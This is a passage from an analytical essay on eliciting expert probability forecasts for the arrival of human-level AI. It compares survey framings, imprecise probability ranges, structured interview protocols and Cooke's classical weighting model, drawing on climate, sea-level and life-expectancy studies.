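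Another approach is to keep the experts' complete probability assignments together as a set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana argued in 2018 that pooling into sets has attractive properties that no rule with a single exact result can match. The encyclopedia illustrates a problem with averaging using two events that everyone considers unrelated, such as HLMI by 2043 and a large earthquake in Chile that year. One expert gives each event a chance of one third, and another gives each two thirds. The average is 50% for each event, so the chance that both happen should be 25% if they are unrelated. But averaging the experts' chances that both happen gives 27.8%, which makes the earthquake look like evidence for HLMI. A set containing just the two experts' opinions doesn't create this false link. Levi, however, wanted such sets to include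 every weighted average of their members, which would bring the false link back.

### Ranges for climate tipping points

The study by Kriegler and colleagues is a good test of whether wide, conflicting ranges can still be useful. They asked climate scientists about events with few data and no reliable models. These included the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions and a near-shutdown of the Atlantic's overturning circulation.

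Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts answered an interactive computer questionnaire. They chose which events to comment on and rated their own expertise. For each event, they considered three paths of global warming up to 2200: less than 2°C above the temperature in 2000, 2–4°C, and more than 4°C. The question was whether warming would trigger the event, meaning start it or make it inevitable, since an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt.

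In the questionnaire, experts first said whether triggering or not triggering was more probable. They next crossed out verbal labels, such as "likely", that didn't fit their belief, and then gave cautious lower and upper probabilities. The software checked the answers for consistency, and the experts could revise them after seeing the compiled results. They could also decline to give numbers, and nine did so throughout, leaving 43 experts.

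The ranges were very wide. A third of them covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%, as did 38% of those from the experts who knew most about an event. The experts also disagreed widely with one another. The bottom of the range was 0% in 71% of cases under low warming, 33% under medium warming and 10% under high warming.

Still, some conclusions survived. Kriegler and colleagues called a risk "significant" if its lower probability was above about 10%, and "large" if it was above about 50%. Under high warming, most experts considered every one of the five risks significant, and most considered those to Greenland and the Amazon large. The researchers then combined the ranges of the best-qualified experts, allowed for the ways in which one event could make another more or less likely, and calculated lower bounds on the chance of triggering at least one of the five:

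| Warming above the temperature in 2000 | Equal weights | Weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

Nearly all the upper bounds were close to 100%, so they provided almost no information. But the lower bounds were high enough to challenge the idea that these were remote risks. Economists had put the chance of a climate catastrophe costing a quarter of the world's output at 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C. Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because nobody knew how much economic damage the tipping points would do.

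Volunteers may have been more worried than other scientists, and asking about a disaster can make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues think ranges reduce the second problem, because an expert can express concern with a high upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. Many of the lower probabilities were zero, which suggests that people used ranges this way.

A similar survey of AI researchers could show whether most of them put the low end of their probability range for HLMI within ten years above 10%, even if it didn't produce a useful arrival date. Single-number answers can't show this, because someone who answers "10%" may have a range of 0–30%.

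### Ranges can be incoherent too

An expert's ranges must still obey the rules of probability, so at least one arrival curve has to fit them all. Suppose she says that the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30–40%, and that the chance will reach 50% in 10 to 15 years. Any curve that reaches 50% by year 15 is still at 50% or more in year 20, so no curve fits both answers. If she had said "30–50%" and "17 to 34 years", her answers would be consistent, because a curve that is at 40% after 20 years and reaches 50% after 25 fits both.

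An expert's ranges can also be wider than her other answers allow. If she gives HLMI a 20–60% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 10–50% chance by 2043, her answers are consistent only if both probabilities are between 20% and 50%, because the probability by 2043 can't be lower than the probability by 2033.

AI Impacts could test whether imprecise credences explain the gap between the two question forms by asking each randomly assigned group for ranges. If most people's ranges were wide and those from the two groups largely overlapped, the 17-year gap would mostly reflect how people pick one number when they have no exact number in mind. If both groups gave narrow ranges that were far apart, imprecision could not be the explanation. An overlap seems quite likely, given how wide the climate scientists' ranges were. But imprecision only explains why the answers can move, not why the fixed-years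 form produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Something about the question must push people towards the same end of their ranges each time.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is harder to explain this way. A researcher whose range for both events within 20 years was 2–30% could give the median answers, 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, without contradicting any firm belief, and a range that wide would not be unusual. But she would have to pick from the top of her range for HLMI and from the bottom for FAOL. If she picked at random, she would often give FAOL the higher probability. The fixed-probabilities medians are even harder to explain, since she would have to be unsure whether the probability reaches 50% in 20 years or in 70.

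The job questions before the FAOL question probably gave people reasons to expect later dates. If so, their ranges for FAOL would probably be lower too, and asking for two numbers instead of one would leave most of the gap.

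## Fourth view: interview experts in a structured way

According to the fourth view, much of the incoherence in surveys comes from asking people hard questions quickly and without help, and a trained interviewer can find and fix it during the interview. For example, a researcher who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance might have a good reason, or she might have misread a word or never have thought about the two events together. An interviewer could ask her, which ESPAI had no way to do.

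Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, recommends interview protocols that researchers test and refine repeatedly, so that experts consider all the relevant knowledge before they give a probability. He also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It makes sense only when decision makers will not learn enough in time from even the best available research.

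The main reason to take so much care is that people make mistakes without it. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, slides for a talk partly based on that paper, Morgan says that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and that when they start from one number and adjust it, they usually adjust too little. One result is that their ranges are too narrow. Morgan summarizes 21 studies, with over 10,000 questions, in which the true answer should have fallen outside people's ranges 2% of the time but did so more often. Physicists make the same mistake, and for more than two decades their recommended ranges for the speed of light excluded today's best value.

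### How an interview works

In Morgan's example, an imaginary colleague is about to drive to the airport. They agree to consider only the drive itself, in normal traffic, without accidents or ice storms. Morgan asks for the longest it could take, and the colleague says 45 minutes. Morgan then asks whether it has ever taken longer, and the colleague remembers that it once took 60 minutes and he missed his flight. He raises the maximum to 65, then puts the minimum at 25 to 30. Morgan asks for probabilities only after they have set this range. The colleague gives a 98% chance that the drive will take less than 60 minutes and a 65% chance that it will take more than 40. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it.

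A straight line between the last two answers gives about a 51% chance that the drive takes 45 minutes or less, so the colleague's first "maximum" was roughly his median.

The conversation uses both question forms that ESPAI kept separate. Asking for the maximum is like a fixed-probabilities question, and asking for the chance of less than 60 minutes is like a fixed-years question. All the answers go on one curve, so a contradiction shows up immediately.

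An interview about HLMI could go like this:

1. The interviewer and the expert agree on the event. They try the definition on awkward cases, such as whether "every task" includes running a company for a year, and write down what they decide.
2. They go through the evidence. Morgan often gives experts a set of cards, each naming something that could affect the answer. Here the cards might say "computing power" or "new regulation". The expert sorts them first by how strongly they affect the date, then by how much they add to her uncertainty about it.
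3. The interviewer asks for the earliest and latest plausible years. Then the expert imagines that HLMI has arrived even earlier, or even later, and tries to explain how. If she can, she widens the range.
4. The interviewer asks for points in between, in both forms: the year by which the chance reaches 25%, for example, and the chance by 2043.
5. The interviewer draws the curve and shows it to her. If two of her answers conflict, such as "30% by 2043" and "50% by 2040", the interviewer asks which one she trusts less, and why.
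6. She gives her best estimate, and has another chance to revise everything after seeing what other experts said.

The fifth step deals with Savage's complaint that people can't use probability theory to decide which of two conflicting opinions to give up. Anyone who corrects the numbers mechanically has to guess which one to change, but the expert may know that she gave one of them without thinking.

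Morgan usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and can point out when an answer seems to conflict with published work. This gives the interviewer information that a survey would miss. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study and changes the answer, but more often the expert knows about it and explains why it isn't trustworthy.

### Long interviews with climate scientists

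Climate researchers have interviewed experts this way since the 1990s. In *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, Morgan and Keith (1995) studied experts' opinions about how much the world would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Both later worked on a study of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south.

Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues spent two years developing a 60-page interview for *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007). They tested it on a senior scientist and sent it to the participants about two weeks ahead. Between July and September 2004, two of the researchers visited 12 leading experts and interviewed each for five to seven hours, encouraging them to look things up during the interview.

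All 12 experts accepted the proposed definition of the circulation. But the interviewers realized partway through that one of their terms did not make clear which part of the North Atlantic it covered, and they had to specify it.

The experts broadly agreed about the present state of the current, with median estimates of its strength running from 14 to 18 million cubic metres of water per second, although climate models ranged from 10 to 30. They disagreed about whether warming would make the circulation collapse. Three experts gave at least a 40% chance that, if the world warmed by 4°C by 2100, a collapse would happen or become unavoidable by then. Three others considered it impossible. The experts still disagreed after hours of careful questioning, but Zickfeld and colleagues had not tried to produce agreement. They wanted to know the range of mainstream opinion, and pointed out that an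 outlier may be right.

The interviews didn't remove every apparent contradiction either. The experts had also estimated the current's strength in 2100 in a scenario with the same 4°C of warming. For nine of them, the two sets of answers were reasonably consistent. The other two had given a collapse a much lower chance in the second set. Their answers can still be reconciled, since a collapse could be unavoidable by 2100 but not yet complete. When Zickfeld and colleagues asked, one of the two could not easily reconstruct his reasoning and left his answers unchanged. The other had a chance to review the paper and sent no corrections. It would have been better to compare the answers during the interview, while both experts still remembered what they meant.

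### Asking about ice sheets three times

Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise*, tested whether experts' answers were stable. In 2010 they invited 26 experts to estimate how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level. Fourteen answered, and 13 of them answered the same questions again in 2012 without looking at their earlier replies.

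The panel's combined forecasts from the two rounds were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.988, even though some experts said they had changed their minds. The main difference was in the upper limit for West Antarctica's contribution in 2100, which rose from 10.5 to 16.9 millimetres a year, while the central estimate hardly moved. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to track a panel's opinion, but it is weaker evidence that individual experts' opinions were stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in a combined forecast.

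*Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used a more thorough procedure. Early in 2018, 13 experts met for two days in Washington and nine met near London. They discussed the questions as a group, then answered privately, taking about six to eight hours. For each quantity they gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. On the second day they saw preliminary results and could revise their answers, but few did.

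| Survey | Warming by 2100 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.5°C | 10 cm | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2018 | 2°C | −5 cm | 18 cm | 73 cm |
| 2018 | 5°C | −1 cm | 43 cm | 170 cm |

These are the combined forecasts of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100. The comparison is rough because the questions and temperatures differed, but the 2018 range for 2°C of warming is already slightly wider than the 2012 range for 3.5°C. The experts were less certain after six more years of research, probably because they had learned about new ways ice sheets might break up. So we shouldn't judge an elicitation by whether its ranges shrink.

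Two of the 22 experts also misunderstood the questionnaire, although all were specialists who had been briefed in advance and had discussed the questions together. One in London used different definitions of the physical processes from those in the questionnaire, and one in Washington misread the baseline. Bamber and colleagues left out their answers. AI researchers filling in a form alone are unlikely to make such mistakes less often.

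### Cooke's classical model

Bamber and colleagues weighted experts by performance rather than equally. They used the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, which scores experts on test questions from their own field that only the organizers know the answers to. In the ice sheet studies, for example, experts had to estimate how much mass Iceland's main glaciers gained or lost in 2009/10.

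The expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each test question. These three marks create four intervals. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how far the expert is from this:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, pᵢ is the share that should have fallen there, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The sum is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, so 1 is the best score and 0 the worst.

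Someone could get a good calibration score with very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the information score is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the scale that interval i takes up. The scale runs from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave (or the true answer, if it lies outside them), plus 10% at each end. The expert's overall information score is the average across the questions. The weight is proportional to calibration times information, but an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight. With a cutoff, experts maximize their expected long-run weight only by stating the percentiles they believe.

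Suppose Gita, Henrik and Ines answer 20 test questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three always give a median of 50. Gita's outer percentiles are always 30 and 70, Henrik's are 40 and 60, and Ines's are 45 and 55.

| | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 74% |
| Henrik | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.105 | 1.15 | 26% |
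| Ines | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0% |

Half of the true answers fell outside the ranges that Ines thought had a 90% chance of containing them. Her calibration score is below the cutoff of 0.01 that Bamber and colleagues used, so she gets no weight. If Gita gives HLMI by 2043 a 20% chance, Henrik 60% and Ines 90%, the weighted forecast is about 30%, compared with 57% under equal weights.

Weights make a big difference with real experts too. In the 2018 study, calibration scores varied by seven orders of magnitude and information scores by only a factor of three, so calibration largely determined the result. Eight experts passed the cutoff, but a stricter one, chosen to give the best combined score, would have left two. In an earlier trial with nine experts, switching from equal to performance-based weights cut the median contribution to sea level from 58 to 31 centimetres. That change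 came from the analysis alone and was proportionally larger than many framing effects.

The number of test questions matters a lot. Bamber and Aspinall used only four in 2013 and acknowledged that more would have been better. With four questions, one true answer in each interval gives a calibration of 0.25, so someone as overconfident as Ines would easily pass. Yet the weights could still change the conclusion. In 2010, the panel's estimate of the chance that the recent ice loss was part of a long-term trend was about 60% with equal weights and 34% with performance weights.

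The 2018 workshops used 16 test questions, which makes their weights more trustworthy. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) also reports that performance weights did better than equal weights on test questions held back from the scoring.

### Should the experts converge?

Structured methods differ on whether experts should end up agreeing. Morgan generally prefers to show each expert's distribution separately. He argues that if experts have different theories of how something works, the combined distribution may represent nobody's judgment. Cooke's model combines the experts' distributions with a formula and leaves their opinions as they are.

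The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines experts' judgments through discussion. Experts first write down their own judgments, then explain them to each other with a facilitator's help. Finally, they agree on one distribution that an impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion, which they can do without giving up their own opinions. *Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of advice on structured elicitation, notes that the European Food Safety Authority's guidance covers SHELF, the classical model and a version of Delphi. In Delphi, experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

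Nuclear engineers assess earthquake risk with a procedure named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Experts first argue for their own models, then have to evaluate everyone's. The result should represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold. Zickfeld and colleagues group SSHAC with Delphi as methods that aim for consensus. But SSHAC experts try to agree on what the whole field thinks, so they can accept the final distribution and still disagree about earthquakes.

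In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them, and then make private estimates again. The organizers combine the second estimates with a formula. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that experts don't have to reach a consensus or even change their first estimates. The discussion concentrates on the points where they disagree most.

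For AI dates, a discussion that clears up misunderstandings seems more useful than one that aims for agreement. If two researchers give different dates because one includes kindergarten teachers in FAOL and the other forgot them, they should find that out. If they disagree about whether current methods can produce HLMI at all, a single agreed curve would hide that disagreement, which is the most important thing a reader could learn from them. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, De Vries and van de Wal similarly objected that the 2013 ice sheet study left the experts' strong disagreement largely undiscussed.

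Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke replied that if experts had split into two schools with ranges that did not overlap, the question might have been ambiguous, and the organizers would normally have gone back to the experts. The ice sheet experts had not split this way, but the ESPAI respondents may well have, given the two clusters of FAOL forecasts.

### Structured elicitation for AI risks

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the IDEA protocol to estimate the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts saw the hardest task that an imaginary language model could solve on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and then estimated the chance that a criminal group with access to the model would successfully develop and deploy malware.

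*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extended this to a larger model of cyber risk, with nine experts and two rounds. For each factor and each level of AI capability, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. To limit the number of estimates, the researchers skipped factors that already had a baseline probability of at least 85%.

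Both designs would help with some of ESPAI's problems. An expert who has just seen a specific task knows what the imaginary AI system can do and doesn't have to guess what "high-level" means. Asking about several levels of capability also helps check whether an expert's answers are coherent, because a better hacking assistant should not normally make an attack less likely to succeed. But these experts estimated what would happen if an AI system had a certain ability. They did not have to estimate when a system would have it, which is the hard part of forecasting HLMI.

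*Scalable Delphi* (2026) replaces the people with language models. Several play experts with different backgrounds, and another acts as mediator and passes anonymous summaries between them. Researchers can rerun the process with one thing changed, so they could cheaply test dozens of wordings of the HLMI question. That might be a good way to find confusing questions before putting them to humans. The results wouldn't show what AI researchers believe, though, and language models may not react to wording as people do.

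### Can interviews improve forecasts of AI's arrival?

Cooke's model needs test questions that reveal who is good at the real question. For AI, organizers could ask about the best score on a benchmark in six months, or how much computing power a recent model used. But someone who can judge those numbers well may be unable to judge when machines will outperform people at everything. The experts in the Atlantic study, for example, gave similar estimates of the current's present strength, so a test question about it would hardly have separated those who expected a collapse from those who thought it impossible. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the more general point that it is hard to calibrate experts against known data when nobody has observed the phenomenon before.

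Test questions could still identify people whose ranges are much too narrow, but they can't justify giving one researcher's date for HLMI ten times as much weight as another's.

Morgan's more basic doubt is that some people know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it. He is most suspicious of forecasts that depend on how individuals and societies behave. ESPAI reduces this dependence by telling respondents to think about feasibility instead of adoption. But investment and regulation also affect when HLMI becomes feasible, and an interview can make an expert's forecast coherent without improving the information behind it.

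One way round this is to break the question up. *Structured expert judgment* (2015) quotes the volcanologist Willy Aspinall as saying that Cooke's method can't settle something as broad as the climate in 50 years, but can deal with small, specific parts of it. For FAOL, the parts might be particular occupations. The interviewer would also have to ask how the occupations are connected, as Bamber and colleagues did for the ice sheets. Suppose that each of ten difficult occupations has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. The chance that all ten will be is about 35% (0.9¹⁰) if they are independent, but 90% if the same breakthrough would automate all of them. Nobody asked ESPAI's respondents about these connections, and many of those who gave very late dates for FAOL may not have considered them.

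Agreeing on a definition is probably the easiest part. Zickfeld's experts all accepted one for the day, and an interviewer could quickly find out whether people understand "task" and "occupation" differently by asking them. I expect such differences to explain more of the gap between HLMI and FAOL than of the gap between the two question forms, whose wording is much less ambiguous.

The time interviews take is a bigger obstacle. Giving each of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey a six-hour interview would take more than eight years of full-time work, even with no preparation. Researchers would have to interview a small sample, and a dozen people chosen for their range of views can't show what the typical AI researcher thinks. It also isn't clear which parts of an interview are worth the time. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that the recommendations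 for almost every choice of method had little empirical evidence behind them.

### Removing incoherence or hiding it

People may also learn to give consistent answers without forming a better opinion. When Morgan's imaginary colleague has to name a minimum, he says, "I know now that you're going to push on me", and offers a range before anyone has challenged him. He may have thought harder, or he may just want to avoid another question.

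Experts can contradict themselves when they can't check their earlier answers. Zickfeld and colleagues asked each expert to draw how the Atlantic circulation would change if carbon dioxide doubled, and again if it quadrupled. The two scenarios were identical for the first 70 years, so the two drawings should have matched over that period. Some experts drew a stronger response for those years in the second drawing, because they didn't have the first in front of them. Zickfeld and colleagues treated the difference as a sign of how precise the drawings were. If the experts had been shown their first drawing, they could have copied it, which would have removed both the contradiction and the information about precision.

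Ideally, experts who become more coherent also become more realistic about what they don't know. A study of risks to bays in New Zealand describes this combination in its title, *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*. Experts who only wanted to look consistent would have little reason to become less certain. But if an interview has to end with a single probability curve, even an expert with no precise opinion will give one. In *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty*, Millner, Calel and colleagues point out that standard methods assume that probabilities can capture what experts know. An interviewer could avoid this assumption by letting the expert draw an upper and a lower curve.

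AI Impacts could test whether interviews remove the framing effect or only make each expert's answers consistent with each other. It could start half of the interviews with the fixed-years question and half with the fixed-probabilities question, and record every answer before showing anyone a curve. If the final curves from the two halves were still about 17 years apart, the experts would probably have made their later answers fit their first ones. If the curves were close together, the discussion would have overcome the framing effect. The test would take several dozen interviews because researchers' dates vary so much.

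A cheaper test would be to interview the same experts again months later, as Bamber and Aspinall did. The interviewer would ask each expert the other form of the question without showing her the old curve. If she had settled on an opinion, her new answer should lie close to that curve, apart from any change she can explain by recent news.

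## Is there a settled belief behind the answers?

Averaging the answers and correcting them both make most sense if each researcher has one opinion about HLMI, which the two question forms measure with different errors, just as two bathroom scales can give different readings of the same weight. Many psychologists think that people often have no such opinion about an uncertain quantity and construct a number when asked, from whatever comes to mind. A differently worded question then leads to a different number, and neither number is an inaccurate report of an opinion the person already held.

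An analyst could work out how far off each form of the question is and subtract the error if all the forms measure one belief. But if people construct their answers when asked, the error measured in one survey may differ in size or even direction in the next.

AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* names the ESPAI pattern. Fixed-years answers give later forecasts than fixed-probability answers, and slightly flatter curves. AI Impacts had not seen this bias anywhere else, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that it affected every forecasting question in 2016. Some similar experiments on other subjects found large effects in the opposite direction.

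### Living to 85 or dying by 85

The closest comparison to these forecasts comes from surveys that ask people how long they expect to live. Death, like HLMI, has an unknown date, and we can plot a person's opinion about it as a curve of probability over time.

Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013), in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, ran three studies with 2,300 people. Alliance for Lifetime Income's *New Takes on the Annuity Puzzle* (2022) describes them in detail. In the first study, 1,444 Americans aged 18 to 83 answered using on-screen sliders. Half gave the chance they would live to a certain age or older, and the other half the chance they would die at that age or younger. The two chances should add up to 100%, so it shouldn't matter which one people give.

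People's estimates of how long they will live depend heavily on how the question is worded. People asked for their chance of living to 85 put it at 55%. People asked for their chance of dying by 85 put it at 68%, which leaves a 32% chance of being alive. Across three studies, answers to the "live to" question implied lives 7 to 9 years longer than answers to the "die by" question.

In the third study, people also listed what they had been thinking about, and later marked each thought as more about living, more about dying, or neither. The "live to" group had more thoughts about living to 85 and fewer about dying, according to *Life Expectancy Predictions*, a summary by the study's funder, the Russell Sage Foundation. They also had more positive thoughts, which were associated with higher estimates. This supports the idea that people build the answer from what the question brings to mind.

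The wording of a question can affect people's answers more than facts do. In *Friends, family and framing*, Bateman, Teppa and Thorp told people how long their peers or their own parents and grandparents had lived. This information affected their expectations much less than whether the question said "live to" or "die by".

However, a framing effect doesn't prove that there is no settled belief. *Die-by Framing both Lengthens and Shortens Life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) shows how such an effect could arise from a reporting error. Suppose a woman believes she has a 15% chance of being alive at 95, but always overstates percentages by five points. Asked for her chance of being alive at 95, she says 20%. Asked for her chance of having died by then, she says 90% instead of 85%, which implies a 10% chance of being alive. Her answers are inconsistent even though her belief is the same in both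 cases.

### When the effect reverses

Payne and colleagues varied the event but always asked for probabilities at fixed ages. Comerford and Robinson also varied the kind of answer, which brings their experiment closer to ESPAI. They randomly assigned 417 British people to four groups. Two groups gave probabilities for ages 65, 75, 85 and 95, and the researchers fitted a curve to find the age at which the chance of death reached 50%. The other two groups named the age they would "live to" or "die by".

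The table compares the average ages with the average for people who named the age they would live to. The figures are approximate because they come from rounded differences.

| | Named an age | Gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| "Live to" | 0 | 1 year later |
| "Die by" | 3 years later | 6 years earlier |

When people gave probabilities, they predicted shorter lives if asked about "die by" rather than "live to", as in the earlier studies. When they named an age, "die by" led them to predict longer lives. Comerford and Robinson hadn't expected this reversal, so they repeated the age-naming part in a nationally representative survey. The reversal appeared again, with average answers of 83.5 years for "die by" and 81.7 for "live to".

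They could not explain it. A reviewer of the paper suggested that people asked what age they will live to count only ages they can positively imagine reaching, while people asked what age they will die by rule out only ages that seem impossible. Doubtful ages would then count only in the second case.

The bottom row is the best comparison with ESPAI. Asking people "What is the chance that you will die by 85?", a fixed-years question, gave dates nine years earlier than asking them to name an age. But for HLMI, the fixed-years form gives dates 17 years later.

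"What age will you die by?" mentions no probability, and some people may have answered with an age they were fairly sure not to outlive, whereas ESPAI asked for the year at which the chance reaches 50%. This difference could account for some of the nine years, but the experiment still doesn't support a general rule that fixed dates make people expect events later.

Someone who thinks people have settled opinions can explain all this by assuming a separate error for each combination of wording and answer. But then nobody could predict which way a new question would shift people's answers, and an error measured on questions about death would be useless for correcting answers about AI.

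### One person, two answers

The experiments described so far compared different groups, but Rappange, van Exel and Brouwer (2016), in *A short note on measuring subjective life expectancy*, asked the same Dutch people both ways. In an online questionnaire, respondents first gave the age they expected to reach, then their chances of living to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The researchers excluded anyone whose chances rose with age or never crossed 50%, along with several other groups, which left 737 people.

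The ages people named averaged 80.2, and the ages at which their probabilities crossed 50% averaged 83.6. This 3.4-year difference is small compared with the differences for individuals, which ranged from 32 years in one direction to 40 in the other.

The correlation between the two answers was 0.52, where 1 would mean that one answer perfectly predicts the other. If both answers reflected the same belief plus independent errors of the same size, about half of the variation between people's answers would come from their beliefs and half from error.

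Yet answers could also be correlated without any stored number. People whose relatives had died before 75 gave ages nearly five years lower than people whose relatives had died between 75 and 85, whichever way the researchers asked. They can work from what they know about their parents' deaths each time. AI researchers may likewise draw on the same papers and demonstrations whichever form of the question they get, so their answers to the two forms could be correlated even if none of them had ever thought of a date for HLMI. This would also explain why both forms gave earlier dates after ChatGPT.

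Rappange and colleagues cite similar results for Australians aged 50 to 74. Even among those who gave consistent survival probabilities, very few gave a life expectancy that matched those probabilities.

The people whose two answers agreed best were younger or had higher incomes, which the researchers think may reflect more skill with probabilities. AI researchers should have plenty of that skill, so if it were enough to make answers consistent, the gap in ESPAI should have been much smaller.

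### Formats that make people look more or less certain

Decision analysts have compared the two forms for decades, usually to find out which is easier to use. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) used a probability wheel, a spinner with a coloured sector whose size sets the odds. In one method, people were given a fixed sector and looked for the value of a quantity that matched it. In the other, they were given a fixed value and judged its probability. The second method, which corresponds to the fixed-years form, did slightly but consistently better, for example by producing curves that were less likely to double back on themselves. It was also a little faster, and most people preferred it.

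Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, asked 1,147 people to answer forecasting questions, such as the closing value of the US dollar in Russian roubles, by giving both probabilities and quantiles. For the quantiles, people had to name a value for each of five rising percentages. Some gave values that fell, or rose and then fell, which suggests that they hadn't understood the format. But quantiles also distinguished consistently good forecasters better. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for probabilities.

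The lower correlation is weak evidence about whether people's opinions were stable, so we can't conclude from it that naming values gets closer to a stable belief. Zhu and colleagues found in simulations that the scoring method for probabilities can hide differences in skill, because a poor forecaster who puts all the probability on one outcome sometimes gets a perfect score by luck.

The format also affects how certain people seem. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson found in 1999 that the same people can look overconfident in one response format and much less so in another. In 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin reduced overconfidence by giving people a range and asking how likely it was to contain the answer. When people have to name a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer, they make it too narrow. A commenter who recommended the paper on the blog post *An idea for getting approximately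 calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) thought that "No mathematical method of fixing it will work consistently".

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) went further and showed people every possible outcome. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* describes how their subjects forecast the high temperature in Pittsburgh one month ahead. Some gave a 90% range, some gave their 5th and 95th percentiles, and others divided 100% among nine temperature bands covering the whole scale. Haran and his coauthors presented the bands as a simple remedy for ranges that are too narrow.

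But bands can also distort answers, because people drift towards giving each listed option an equal share, as Fox and Clemen showed in 2005. A person who knows nothing about Pittsburgh can put 11% in each of nine bands and appear suitably cautious. If a survey about HLMI offered the options "before 2040", "2040 to 2060" and "after 2060", people would drift towards giving each one 33%. If the survey split the last option into three, they would drift towards giving "before 2040" 20%, although nothing about AI had changed.

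Economists worry about this because central banks ask the public about inflation in much the same way. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations is one of many surveys that ask for percentage chances (Comerford, 2021). In two large experiments, Becker, Duersch and Eife found that moving the inflation ranges on offer up or down moved people's forecasts in the same direction, and that narrowing the ranges made the forecasts bunch together. People seem to treat the scale as a hint about what is normal.

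The most extreme case is the drop in extinction estimates that Karger and colleagues found for the Forecasting Research Institute. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the institute's tournament on existential risks, which ran from June to October 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute also surveyed college graduates, and the large drop appeared among them. When the question asked for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 was 5%. With the "1 in X" format and its examples of rare events, it was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

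A LEAP author, replying to Yarrow's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, called this a problem of measuring very low probabilities rather than a framing effect in the usual sense. This has some merit, because people who want to say "very unlikely" may write 1% or 5% when smaller percentages look odd. The examples also changed along with the format, so either could have caused the drop. Still, nobody who firmly believed 5% would write "1 in 15 million", and it is hard to see what single opinion those graduates could have had. HLMI forecasts mostly lie between 10% and 90%, where percentages are easier to use, so the same change would probably affect them far less.

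### Which explanations fit the AI answers?

The experiments suggest several mechanisms that might lead fixed-years answers to imply later arrival. Each can be checked against the median HLMI answers from 2023. The second column of the table shows the fixed-years group's answers, and the third shows the chances implied by joining the fixed-probabilities group's answers with straight lines. The other two columns show predictions, which are explained below.

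| Period | Fixed-years answers | Fixed-probabilities curve | Equal shares | 60% of the fixed-probabilities curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 23% | 25% | 14% |
| 20 years | 30% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | 50% | 77% | 75% | 46% |

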